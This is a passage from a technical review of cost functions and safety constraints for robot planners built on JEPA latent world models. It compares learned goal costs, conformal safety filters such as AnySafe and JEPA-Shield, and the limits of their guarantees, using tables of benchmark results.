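A larger search with the original distance still succeeded only 2.5% of the time. The distance between decoded positions is easy to interpret because it is the distance between two points on the floor plan. But unlike the trained network, it requires thousands of labeled positions and someone who knows that position is what matters.

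### Costs that learn from the order of frames

In a recording, a frame from 5 steps before the end usually shows a state closer to the final one than a frame from 50 steps before the end, so the number of steps between frames roughly measures progress. Li and colleagues trained a small network to estimate how many steps apart two latent states were. They trained it on 100,000 pairs of frames and kept the encoder and predictor frozen. The planner uses the estimated number of steps between a plan's predicted final state and the goal as the plan's cost.

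Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, use only the order of the frames. They take three frames from one recording: an anchor, a near frame that comes later, and a far frame that comes later still. A small network turns each latent state into a new vector, and d is the distance between two of these vectors, multiplied by a learned scale. The loss is

max(0, 1 + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far))

If the near distance is 4 and the far distance is 4.5, the loss is 0.5, and training widens the gap until it is at least 1.

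Yu and Ye also explain why the plain distance flattens out far from the goal. The average squared distance between two frames depends on how strongly their embeddings are correlated. This correlation weakens as the frames get further apart, and once it is close to zero, another step barely changes the distance. At the longest separations they tested, the plain distance gave the lower cost to whichever of two neighboring states was nearer the goal in 53% of comparisons on AntMaze and 50% on the navigation task FourRoom, which is close to guessing. The trained cost did so in 68% and 62%. That is still a weak ranking, but a planner compares many plans and replans often, so even a small advantage can improve the result.

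Both methods depend on existing recordings. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) have the planner collect its own recordings. They freeze the image encoder I-JEPA and train a small adapter that adjusts its embeddings before the planner measures the distance to the goal.

1. The planner starts close to the goal, where the plain distance usually works.
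2. On each successful run, the adapter learns to give later frames a lower cost than earlier ones. It also learns from failed runs, whose frames it ranks by how similar they are to frames from successful runs.
3. The planner starts again from farther away, using the improved cost, and the process repeats.

This took 6,121 runs on DotWall, a two-room task much like Two-Room. It also requires a way to detect when a run has succeeded and to place the agent at chosen starting points. Both are easy in a simulator but difficult with a real robot.

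The table shows success rates in percent for the three methods. Its first row is based on a different set of Two-Room episodes than the one in the table above.

| Method | Task | Latent distance | Trained cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two-Room | 7.0 | 96.7 |
| | Two-Room, with PLDM as the world model | 32.7 | 84.0 |
| | Reacher | 88.7 | 94.0 |
| | Cube | 6.7 | 11.0 |
| Yu and Ye | AntMaze | 18.0 | 58.7 |
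| | FourRoom | 40.7 | 78.7 |
| | Push-T | 40.0 | 51.3 |
| | Cube | 32.0 | 63.3 |
| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | DotWall | 54 | 98 |
| | PointMaze | 82 | 96 |

The gains are largest where walls block the direct route and mostly smaller where the robot has to touch or grasp something. The Cube result in Time-to-Goal is an exception, but Yu and Ye also halved the planning horizon on that task, so the new cost may not account for all of the improvement.

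The recordings largely determine which states a trained cost scores as close to the goal. When Li and colleagues trained only on frames up to 50 steps apart, success fell from 97.5% to 36.7%. When few recordings went through the doorway, success fell to zero. The labels also measure how long the recorded agent took, which can be longer than necessary. If a kitchen robot always wiped the counter before putting a cup away in the recordings, a dirty counter would be scored as many steps from the goal, and the planner might wipe it without being asked.

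Yu and Ye also tried averaging their cost over every predicted state instead of scoring only the last one or two, but success on Cube fell to 4%. They suggest that the averaged cost penalizes the several steps the robot spends far from the goal while it reaches for the cube and prepares the grasp. LeCun's cost module similarly sums energies along the whole path. Summing suits a cost for hazards, which are bad whenever they occur, but a cost that measures progress may need to apply only at the end.

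A distance is also limited by being the same in both directions, whereas knocking a cup off a table takes one step and putting it back takes many. In *Progress-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) add a term to the cost that can differ between the two directions, and train it on step counts together with the encoder and predictor. On Push-T, the resulting cost had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the time between frames, compared with 0.65 for latent distance. Even so, they plan with the plain distance on Push-T and Cube, where contact matters most, and use the trained cost only for navigation and reaching. Training on step counts still raised success on Cube by 14.2 points, because it also changed the embeddings that the plain distance compares.

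### A value function with a fixed cost beneath it

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models*, come closest to LeCun's critic. LeCun is a coauthor. Their network learns to predict the future total of a fixed cost that an engineer can write down: 1 for every step on which the agent is not at the goal, and 0 once it arrives. They train the encoder so that the distance between the embeddings of a state and a goal approximates this total. Each update pulls the distance from a state to the goal toward

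1 + γ × (distance from the next state to the goal)

where γ, a number just below 1, makes later costs count for less.

If γ is 0.9, a state one step from the goal has a total cost of 1, and a state two steps away has a total cost of 1.9. At 50 and 51 steps, the totals are 9.948 and 9.954. The difference between neighboring states has shrunk from 0.9 to about 0.005, so a tiny error in the network's output can reverse their order. Destrade and colleagues use a γ close to 1, which delays this flattening, but they still cite it as a reason their values are less reliable far from the goal. They also say that training seldom samples such distant pairs.

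The loss also gives much more weight to outcomes that were better than expected than to outcomes that were worse, so the estimate approaches the best continuation in the data rather than the average one. This is useful when the recordings come from an agent that moves at random, as these did. But if the robot once walked down the stairs safely and once fell, LeCun's simple critic would learn the average of the two outcomes, while a value function trained this way would learn something close to the safe one, even if the fall was bad luck. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that the method is biased in random environments. Near stairs, a planner would be using value estimates that were too optimistic even before its search exploited any errors in them.

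The comparison uses the same architecture and data for each cost, but not the same world model, because each cost needs its own encoder. The best trained cost allows the distance from one state to another to differ from the distance back. On a wall task with small movements, it succeeded in 71% of trials, compared with 55% for the best encoder trained by prediction. The rates were 96% and 89% with larger movements, and 63% and 54% in mazes that were not in the training data. The maze difference could be due to chance, because there were only 80 maze trials.

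Training the encoder on prediction and value together was worse than training it on value alone. The best jointly trained version fell to 61%, 85% and 43%. An encoder that makes the future easy to predict may therefore not produce the most useful distances for planning.

### A cost on the whole path

*Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole predicted path, not just its end. At each step, a network takes the latent state, the change to the next state, the difference from the goal and how far along the path the step is, and returns a non-negative number. The path's cost is the average of these numbers.

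The network learns from pairs of paths in which one should cost less than the other. The better path is always an expert's recording paired with the goal it reached. The worse one is the same recording paired with another goal, the same recording with noise added to its middle states, or a run in which the planner failed at the same task. To collect the failures, Huang and colleagues ran the planner on 200 tasks after every round of training.

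They also train the encoder on these comparisons, so LeWorldModel and Traj-LeWM differ in both the encoder and the cost. The table separates these two changes and gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Cost used for planning | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | Two-Room | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | Distance at the end | 96 | 74 | 86 | 87 | 85.8 |
| Traj-LeWM | Distance at the end | 98 | 80 | 84 | 94 | 89.0 |
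| Traj-LeWM | Trained path cost | 78 | 69 | 94 | 80 | 80.3 |
| Traj-LeWM | Both | 99 | 88 | 93 | 94 | 93.5 |

With the model held fixed, the trained cost alone was worse than the distance on three of the four tasks, but adding it to the distance raised the average by 4.5 points. This result is less dramatic than those from navigation, and probably more typical. The two costs err in different cases. When Huang and colleagues compared successful and failed runs that ended at nearly the same latent distance from the goal, the path cost ranked the successful run first in 83% to 94% of pairs, depending on the task.

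On a real Franka arm, with each goal only 1.5 seconds away, Traj-LeWM reached 14 of 20 goals with two collisions, and LeWorldModel reached 10 with four. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

A cost on the whole path has the same form as one of LeCun's guardrails, but different content. It penalizes paths that don't look like an expert's, so it would discourage a dangerous shortcut only because the experts hadn't taken it. If the experts routinely passed the gripper close to someone's face, the trained cost would favor doing the same.

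### Using the predictor's own training loss as the cost

In their model, S-JEPA, Hu and colleagues train the predictor as a denoiser and reuse its training loss as the planning cost, so they don't need a separate cost network.

1. During training, the predictor receives the embedding of a real future frame with random noise mixed in, along with the current frames and the actions that led to the future one. It has to output the clean embedding, and the loss is its squared error.
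2. During planning, the embedding of the goal takes the place of the future frame. The planner adds noise to it and gives the predictor the actions of a candidate plan.
3. The predictor again tries to output the clean embedding. Its squared error is the energy of the plan, written E.
4. The planner repeats this at two levels of noise, adds the results and looks for the plan with the lowest total.

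The energy is low when the plan makes the goal a plausible outcome, because the actions then help the predictor recover it. Hu and colleagues make this precise by adapting an earlier theorem about denoisers. Let p(g | a) be the probability density that the model gives to the goal g if the robot carries out plan a. Then

−log p(g | a) ≤ ½ ∫ E(a, γ) dγ + C

where γ is the ratio of signal to noise in the noisy goal and C is the same for every plan. The left side is small when the goal is likely. A plan with a low energy over all noise levels therefore gives the goal a high likelihood, at least according to the model. The planner samples only two levels, so it doesn't compute the bound itself. On one benchmark, though, its ranking of plans had a correlation of 0.97 with a much finer calculation.

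If the noise is strong enough, the noisy goal contains no information about the goal, so the predictor's best output is the average of all the futures that the plan allows. Its squared error is then the squared distance between that average and the goal, which is the cost that DINO-WM uses. Latent distance is therefore the high-noise limit of this energy. With very little noise, the predictor can recover the goal without using the actions, so the energy barely depends on the plan, and the useful noise levels are between these two extremes.

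To illustrate the difference, suppose a robot has to move a block to position 1. Plan A sends the block to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and Plan B always sends it to 0.5. The table gives the energies for an ideal denoiser.

| Noise added to the goal (standard deviation) | Energy of plan A | Energy of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

At high noise, the cost of plan A comes from its average outcome, 0, where the block never goes, so the planner chooses plan B, which never reaches the goal. At low noise, the noisy goal usually shows which of plan A's two outcomes is relevant, so the planner chooses plan A and succeeds half the time. If each plan has only one possible outcome, apart from a little random scatter, the cost ranks plans in the same order as the hand-written distance at every noise level.

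Which plan people would prefer depends on what happens when plan A fails. The likelihood of reaching position 1 is the same whether a failure leaves the block at −1 or on the floor. A hazard cost averaged over the possible futures, which LeCun's design allows, would respond to the difference.

### How S-JEPA did against the distance

Hu and colleagues built a simulated version of this problem. A wall has two doors that look alike, and one of them, chosen at random, is blocked. The goal is just beyond the wall, between the doors. With the energy, the agent reached the goal in 86% of 50 trials, compared with 42% when the same predictor used only the high-noise level and 38% with DINO-WM. The DINO-WM agent usually failed by driving up to the wall opposite the goal and stopping there. When the same door was always open, the agent succeeded 90% of the time both with the energy and with the high-noise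 level alone.

In CALVIN, a harder test, a simulated arm moves blocks, opens a drawer and works switches. The encoder was a frozen V-JEPA 2. The table shows success over 1,011 tasks for predictors trained to predict half a second or two seconds ahead.

| Predictor and cost | Goal | Half a second | Two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor, latent distance | Image | 27% | 31% |
| S-JEPA, high-noise limit | Image | 32% | – |
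| S-JEPA, energy | Image | 46% | 57% |
| S-JEPA, energy | Typed instruction | 52% | 63% |

In the headline comparison, the trained cost scored 63% when given an instruction, and the hand-written distance scored 31% when given a goal image. The two systems also used different predictors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cost. The cleanest test of the cost alone used the same predictor and the same images, and the trained cost scored 46% against 32% for the distance. That 14-point gain came mainly from tasks where the predictor's samples of the future disagreed. The gain was 22 points in the third of tasks where they disagreed most and 4 points in the third where they disagreed least, which fits the theory well.

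The real-arm trials covered five tasks, with 20 trials per task. A person judged the videos without knowing which planner was running. The table shows the number of successes.

| Task | Latent distance, image | S-JEPA, image | S-JEPA, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 14 | 19 | 19 |
| Push | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Open a drawer | 11 | 16 | 19 |
| Press a button | 9 | 15 | 18 |
| Pick up an object | 14 | 19 | 20 |
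| Total of 100 | 60 | 85 | 94 |

Both predictors learned from the same robot data, but they are different networks, so some of the 25-point gain from images may come from better prediction.

Instructions did slightly better than images in both settings. Hu and colleagues think this is because a photograph specifies details that the planner can't control. Given an instruction, the same network generates a goal embedding from the text and the current scene, and the planner works toward that embedding. If someone has put a phone on the table since the goal photograph was taken, a goal generated from the current scene should probably include the phone, so the planner would be less likely to push it off, though nobody has tested this directly.

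An instruction can also help when the goal image leaves the task ambiguous, for example by showing a cube in a cup but not which of two cups it was. In one set of trials with such images, the arm completed 12 of 30 tasks from the image alone and 26 of 30 when the planner summed the energies of the image and an instruction.

Because the energy estimates how plausible the goal is, it can also work as a monitor. In ten trials where the goal photograph showed an object that wasn't in the scene, such as a banana in a bowl, the energy of every candidate plan stayed above a fixed threshold and the arm never moved. In other trials, the arm stopped when the energy of doing nothing leveled off. The decision to stop agreed with a person's judgment in 87 of 100 trials with images and 92 of 100 with instructions.

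An agent that refuses an impossible goal is safer than one that keeps trying to reach it. But Hu and colleagues don't report the same ten trials with latent distance. That distance would also be high if the banana were missing, so a threshold on it might have worked too. The energy threshold also stops the robot only when it can't reach the goal. If a harmful goal were easy to reach, its energy would be low and the arm would move.

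Extra search can still exploit this cost. On a released navigation model, increasing the search from one round to three raised the average path error from 1.12 to 1.31. Penalizing actions unlike those in the training data lowered it to 1.08.

### How far these costs are from LeCun's critic

LeCun gives the critic two roles, forecasting the intrinsic cost and supplying costs for subgoals. Most of these trained costs fill only the second role, and most have no intrinsic cost to forecast. Time-to-Goal learns an order, Traj-LeWM learns to prefer an expert's path, and S-JEPA learns what usually follows an action. The value function of Destrade and colleagues does forecast a fixed cost, but that cost only counts the steps until the agent reaches the goal.

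Without an intrinsic cost, these costs don't measure harm. A time-to-goal cost would score a plan that reached the goal quickly as good even if it damaged the robot, whereas a critic trained on LeCun's intrinsic cost would score it as bad. Designers could add separate hazard terms, but those would need their own critic to cover consequences beyond the planning horizon.

Second, engineers can check a critic's forecasts against the intrinsic cost that follows. They can similarly test the network that Li and colleagues trained, because it forecasts a number of steps, which they can count. The outputs of Time-to-Goal and Traj-LeWM have no unit, so engineers can test only whether those outputs rank states or paths correctly.

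A cost in steps could also make trade-offs easier to state. A designer could decide that avoiding passing close to a person is worth a delay of up to 20 steps, and others could understand and dispute that number. Current practice makes such trade-offs harder to state. When Li and colleagues combine their trained cost with latent distance, they rescale both to have the same spread among the plans being compared. If a hazard term were rescaled this way, a large difference in danger within one batch of plans would count about as much as a small difference in another.

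### What a person can check

The plain distance has the shortest formula, but it took measurement to find that position made up less than 1% of the total on Two-Room. The formula's simplicity helps mainly because an engineer only has to look for the fault in the embeddings or the goal image.

In a simple environment, people can check a trained cost network by mapping its output. Mylonas and Spyropoulos do this for DotWall, with maps like the ones that revealed the false basins in Two-Room. On four DotWall layouts that were not in the training data, the plain distance ordered 71.9% of pairs of positions correctly, and the trained cost ordered 85.8% correctly. A kitchen robot has too many coordinates for a complete map.

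The decoded-position cost suggests that a readable cost can succeed almost as often as a trained one. On Two-Room it succeeded in 94.2% of episodes, about 3 points below the trained network. In one test in which both costs ranked the same plans, its rank correlation was 0.86, against 0.73 for the network. For a task that depends on a few quantities people can name, a readable cost over decoded quantities seems preferable to an opaque one that is barely more successful. A trained cost is easier to justify when nobody can list the quantities, although its mistakes are also hardest to notice in that case.

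A likelihood has a clear meaning, so engineers can test it on many plans. On the two-door task, Hu and colleagues executed 300 random plans per trial with each door open. A plan that could reach the goal had a lower energy than one that couldn't about 96% of the time, compared with 71% for the high-noise limit. This test shows how well the energy separates possible plans from impossible ones, but not why a particular plan scored well or whether the goal was good.

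A typed instruction is the easiest of these objectives to read, but the planner optimizes an embedding that the network generates from it, and S-JEPA doesn't turn that embedding into a picture. The network learns what the words mean from recordings with short descriptions, about 5,000 of them for the main CALVIN model. Different samples for the same sentence can also describe different outcomes. When Hu and colleagues generated four goals per instruction and required a plan to suit all of them, success fell from 52% to 47%. It rose to 55% when a plan only had to suit one.

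An operator who types "put the cube in the cup" does not know what goal the system has generated for the planner. Decoding that goal into a picture before the arm moves would let the operator catch some misunderstandings, as long as the picture showed the relevant details.

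## Tests of safety constraints on predicted latent states

The costs compared so far measure only progress toward a goal. LeCun's guardrail terms are meant to rule out harmful plans in any task. Several groups have built working versions since 2025. Those described here set a limit that predicted states may not cross, instead of adding another term to the cost.

### Why a limit differs from a penalty

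Suppose a hospital robot can take three routes, and its designers want it to spend at most 5 seconds within a meter of a person.

| Route | Travel time | Time near a person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 s | 10 s |
| B | 26 s | 5 s |
| C | 30 s | 0 s |

A planner with this limit rejects A and takes B, which is faster than C. A planner that instead minimizes travel time plus a weight times the seconds near a person takes A at any weight below 1 and C at any weight above 1. At exactly 1, A and C tie at 30 and B scores 31, so no weight makes the planner choose B, the route the designers wanted.

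A weight that works for one task can also be too small for another, as with the shortcut past a person in the discussion of LeCun's guardrails. With a weight of 2, the robot takes C. If building work adds 20 seconds to B and C, their scores rise to 56 and 50. The robot then takes A, which has the lowest score at 40. The 5-second limit would still rule A out.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove the same thing for a simple continuous problem, minimizing cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below a limit. For any fixed penalty weight, the minimum is at one end of the range, where the solution either breaks the limit or is needlessly cautious. Their paper is about training neural networks, but the mathematics also applies to planning. If the problem is convex, a suitable weight does exist, though someone still has to find it.

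They also argue that a limit is easier to hold people to. A trip either meets a 5-second limit or doesn't, and raising the limit to 8 visibly relaxes the requirement. Lowering a penalty weight from 2 to 1.5 also relaxes it, but looks like routine tuning. They don't object to penalties for soft preferences, and they accept that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

Penalizing only a plan's excess over the limit comes closer to a true constraint. But according to *CSPO* (2026), a smooth penalty of this kind typically matches the constraint only as its weight goes to infinity. Under extra conditions, certain penalties with a sharp corner at the limit can match it with a finite weight.

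When safety limits are hard constraints, the planner may find no plan that satisfies them, so it needs a safe fallback. A planner that only penalizes violations avoids this problem because it always returns some plan.

### AnySafe: a photograph of what to avoid

A safety filter checks each action that another controller proposes and replaces the action if it looks unsafe. In most filters that work on latent states, engineers fix the meaning of "unsafe" during training. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, let the user define it afterwards by supplying a photograph of a situation the robot must avoid. The filter has four parts:

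1. A small network, the projector, turns latent states into new vectors. Training makes two vectors similar when the situations they represent are similar in a way that matters for safety. The safety margin is the negative of the cosine similarity between the current vector and the photograph's, so it falls as the robot approaches the forbidden situation.
2. A threshold determines how small the margin can get before the state counts as a failure. Agrawal and colleagues set it from pairs of images that people would regard as showing the same failure.
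3. A safety value function estimates how small the margin will get in the future, even if the robot does its best to get away.
4. If the value after the proposed action is above the threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a second policy, trained only to keep away from the forbidden situation, takes over.

Without the discount factor that Agrawal and colleagues use in training, the value function is

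V(z) = min { margin(z), max over actions of V(next z) }

Suppose the threshold is 0.2 and a car's current margin is 0.8. If the car carries out the proposed action, even the best evasive maneuver afterwards will take it through margins of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The value is the smallest of these, 0.1, which is below the threshold, so the filter overrides the action while the car is still well clear. Using the minimum prevents three safe moments from offsetting one collision, which could happen with a sum or average over the path, as in LeCun's cost module.

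During training, any image in the world model's data can serve as the forbidden one, so the value function learns to handle many possible forbidden images. The simulated tests used Dreamer, which isn't a JEPA, and the robot arm used DINO-WM.

In the simulated tests, a car moved at constant speed and could only steer. It started from positions where a perfect controller could always have kept it out of the forbidden area. The table shows how often the car stayed out and how often the filter classified an unsafe state as safe.

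| Filter | Runs that stayed safe | Unsafe states judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| AnySafe | 92.4% | 8.2% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 83.6% | 48.0% |
| Latent filter trained for one fixed area | 90.8% | 4.1% |
| Same idea as AnySafe, using true positions | 98.8% | 5.0% |

Letting the user choose the constraint therefore cost little, but the car still entered the forbidden area in about one run in thirteen.

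Agrawal and colleagues had a Franka arm replay 30 recorded sweeps that pushed chocolates across a table toward places the photographs marked as forbidden. With the filter on, the chocolates came too close to the forbidden arrangement less than 2% of the time. The filter also detected a forbidden area halfway between two others, which three separately trained fixed filters missed.

Similarity between raw embeddings was inadequate because it was noisy and hardly responded to small changes in position. The projector, which used the same embeddings and the arm's pose, did much better. Much as on Two-Room, the embeddings probably contained useful information, but plain similarity gave it too little weight.

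The projector, by contrast, can discard information needed for control. When the value function in the car test received only projected vectors, the car stayed safe in 50.4% of runs. The projector had kept the car's position but dropped its heading, which is needed to steer away from the forbidden place but not to recognize it.

A photograph of what to avoid is as ambiguous as a goal photograph. In the sweeping task, the training labels came from the objects' positions, so the filter compares positions. If a user photographed chocolates next to a sleeping cat, the robot would learn to keep chocolates out of that spot, even if the cat moved. Agrawal and colleagues say that the method needs dense labels and has been shown to work only for images like those in the world model's training data.

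### Conformal prediction

AnySafe's threshold comes from conformal prediction, a way of turning past errors into a safety margin without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Suppose engineers record nine drives that they didn't use for training. For each drive, they note the largest gap between the predicted and real position of the car, in centimeters:

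2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 14

The margin should cover the error on the next drive at least 80% of the time. If the next drive is of the same kind as the nine recorded drives, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It therefore has at least an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest recorded error, which is 9 centimeters. With a 9-centimeter margin, a plan predicted to pass 12 centimeters from a wall is acceptable, but one predicted to pass within 7 centimeters is not.

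With n recorded errors sorted from smallest to largest and an allowed miss rate α, the margin is the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Nine drives are too few for 95% coverage, because the margin would be the tenth error and there are only nine. The engineers would need at least 19 drives.

The statistical assumption is exchangeability, meaning that the new case could appear anywhere in the list of recorded cases without changing the probabilities. If all nine recorded drives were on dry roads, a new drive on a wet road would violate this assumption.

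### JEPA-Shield: checking constraints in physical units

*JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) uses this method with a frozen LeWorldModel to park simulated vehicles seen from above. For the safety check, a separate network converts the world model's predicted latent states into the vehicle's future position and heading, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image. The constraints are that the vehicle must not touch an obstacle, leave the workspace or, if it has a trailer, jackknife.

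The planner surrounds the predicted path with a tube of possible positions and headings. To set the tube's width, Kim, Yuceel and colleagues scaled errors in different quantities to make them comparable, then took the largest error on each of 1,000 held-out trajectories. For 95% coverage, the 951st-smallest of these 1,000 errors determines the width. A plan passes only if the vehicle would meet every constraint anywhere in the tube. For a tractor-trailer, a small uncertainty about the hitch angle makes the tube much wider, because the trailer could swing out to either side.

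Each plan also needs a backup, in this case braking to a stop. The shield first checks that stopping immediately would be safe, then checks driving for one step and stopping, driving for two steps and stopping, and so on. If a check fails, the shield keeps the last plan that passed. The vehicle carries out one step before replanning.

The shield checks every candidate in the search and then the final plan, which is a weighted average of the candidates. The final plan needs its own check because averaging safe plans can produce an unsafe one. If one candidate passes a parked car on the left and another passes it on the right, their average may run into the car.

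The table shows success rates in percent, with 96 trials per task. The third task used a photorealistic reconstruction of a real parking lot.

| Planner | Car | Tractor-trailer | Photorealistic car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for low predicted clearance | 29.2 | 35.4 | 57.3 |
| Physical predictions, no shield | 75.0 | 60.4 | 84.4 |
| Shield without the tube | 78.1 | 72.9 | 97.9 |
| Full JEPA-Shield | 84.4 | 82.3 | 99.0 |

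The full system had no violations in 288 trials. The planner with the clearance penalty had violations in 36.5%, 41.7% and 12.5% of episodes, even though the penalty was large. It relied on a separate network's estimate of clearance, so these failures come from wrong estimates as well as from using a penalty. The tractor-trailer ablation is a cleaner comparison. Adding the shield reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 34.4% to zero. It also raised the success rate, because the vehicle parked successfully in many of the episodes that would otherwise have ended in a crash or a jackknife.

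Both the shield and the tube mattered. Without the tube, violations returned on the first two tasks because the shield checked only the path the model rated most likely. Zero violations in 96 trials is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 3% on each task.

JEPA-Shield's task cost uses the vehicle's position and heading relative to the parking space instead of a goal image. A person can therefore read both the objective and the constraints in physical units, and the JEPA supplies only the predictions. On the same tasks, LeWorldModel with a goal image never parked the geometric car or the tractor-trailer and parked the photorealistic car once.

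### Limits of the 95% guarantee

Kim, Yuceel and colleagues prove that a returned plan will satisfy the constraints with a probability of at least 95% if the vehicle starts with a safe way to stop, obstacles stay still, and the decoded map never understates the unsafe area. The last condition is needed because the tube covers errors in predicted motion but not errors in the map. The proof applies only at the ends of action blocks, which are 0.2 seconds apart, and assumes that the plan is carried out without replanning. In the tests, the vehicles replanned after every block.

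Exchangeability is the most doubtful condition, because the calibration trajectories came from recorded actions of an expert or a controller, while the plan in use is selected by a search. For the tractor-trailer, the planner samples 640 sequences in each of six rounds, and the guarantee does not cover all of these candidates at once.

Suppose the tube is too narrow for 5 plans out of 100, as 95% coverage allows. If the model wrongly predicts that those 5 can pass through a closed gap, they will look like shortcuts and have the lowest costs. The planner will then choose one of them every time, so a guarantee for an average plan will offer little protection. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) connects this to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of a search to select options whose value it overestimates, as the gradient search did on AntMaze.

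Reweighting the calibration data can sometimes correct for such a shift. An agent that picks actions at random with known probabilities can weight each calibration example by the ratio of the action's probability under its current policy to its probability in the calibration data. But *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) argues that this doesn't work for an optimizer that returns a single best decision, because the ratio doesn't exist. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead widens the safety margin at each policy update by a bound on how much the update could increase the error. This method requires knowing such a bound.

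A robot can also widen its safety margin when it detects that its predictions are wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each predicted latent state with the one that the encoder computes a moment later. When the gap grows, their filter covers a larger range of possible states and acts on the worst of them. In a simulated test, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An existing filter relied on disagreement among several predictors, but they all made the same mistake, so disagreement stayed low and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's filter detected the growing error and steered the car away in time.

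Cao and Bansal's world models were also versions of Dreamer, but their method needs only predicted and observed latent states, so it should also work with a JEPA. The method reacts only after an error has appeared, and they say it gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter's own recovery actions can break exchangeability if the calibration data contain no similar actions.

### What "Pixels to Proofs" proves

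Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, account for uncertainty during planning. They train a small model similar to LeWorldModel, with a latent vector of 5 or 12 numbers in the constrained tasks. The planner chooses a path and a rule for correcting deviations from it, then computes a tube around the path that should contain the real latent states. It shrinks the allowed region by the tube's width. In physical terms, if a gripper must stay below 9 centimeters and the tube extends 1.2 centimeters above the planned path, the path must stay below 7.8 centimeters.

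The latent states provably stay inside the tube for the whole plan with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Dividing the allowed failure probability, δ, equally among the steps gives this guarantee. For a 10-step plan with δ = 0.1, each step may fail at most 1% of the time, so the plan fails at most 10% of the time.

The theorem assumes that prediction errors during planning are exchangeable with the calibration errors, and that the tube allows for every error in the calibrated range. It also assumes that the correction rule works for a linear approximation of the learned dynamics, but the calibrated errors don't include the error from that approximation. Nath and colleagues add a constraint that keeps the tube near familiar latent states, which makes exchangeability more plausible but doesn't guarantee it.

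The proof's guarantee also depends on the calibration. For a task with a rope, Nath and colleagues set the allowed miss rate at 0.4, so the guaranteed probability there is at most 60%. The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix it comes from the same expert recordings used to train the models. If the model was trained on those transitions, its errors on them would be smaller than on new ones, and the tube would be too narrow.

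Checking whether a tube in latent space is safe requires knowing which latent states are unsafe. A trained classifier identifies them. Conformal prediction sets the classifier's threshold using images of known violations. The table shows the percentage of safe episodes in the simulated tests, with about 35 episodes per task.

| Planner | Reacher | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0 | 0 | 54.3 |
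| Constraint on the predicted path only | 100 | 30.6 | 69.4 |
| Constraint on the whole tube | 100 | 94.3 | 100 |

On Cube, a hard constraint without a tube failed in more than two-thirds of episodes. Without a tube, the planner can go right up to a limit, where a small prediction error can take it across. A learned value function of the kind AnySafe uses, trained for a fixed constraint, was safe in all Reacher episodes, 37% of Rope episodes and no Cube episodes. Nath and colleagues also moved a real rope with two arms, but without a safety constraint.

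### When safe and unsafe states look the same

All these methods depend on the latent state to distinguish danger from safety. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) prove in *Latent Safety Filters* that a filter can fail completely when the latent state doesn't make this distinction. In their example, the encoder keeps one coordinate and drops another, which grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero. A run that starts at zero stays safe forever, while one that starts slightly above zero becomes increasingly dangerous. The latent states and actions are identical in both runs, so no monitor that uses only those can distinguish them. Cao and Bansal's error signal would stay at zero because the model predicts the latent states perfectly.

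The proof doesn't apply to every quantity missing from the latent state. If the missing quantity settles on its own, or can do only limited damage, engineers can account for it with a finite safety margin. That margin must be large enough for the most dangerous of all the states that the encoder maps to the same latent state.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows a similar failure on a real robot arm holding a pan of wax over a hotplate. A filter trained with an infrared camera lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials, while one with only an ordinary camera let the wax overheat 85% of the time. In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera images could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. When the bottle was full, the camera-only model predicted less than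 a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. Adding a touch sensor nearly eliminated this error.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure the other error that a poor latent state can cause, refusing safe actions. They divide recorded latent states and actions into cells of similar cases. Suppose one cell contains 9 safe cases and 1 unsafe case, and another contains 11 safe cases. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse the whole first cell to avoid accepting the unsafe case, so it refuses at least 9 of the 20 safe cases, or 45%. They call this share the overlap and prove that it is the lowest share of the recorded safe cases that such a filter can refuse without accepting an unsafe one.

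In the test, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. The test compared three latent states, with each filter set to accept about 2% of hazardous actions. The last column comes from separate planning trials.

| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
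| The world model's own | 96–97% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

A trained filter can make different decisions within a cell, so the refusal rates are lower than the overlaps. Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of episodes ended with the ball hitting a wall and 11% with it hitting the block. With the separate encoder, these rates fell to 6% and 1%.

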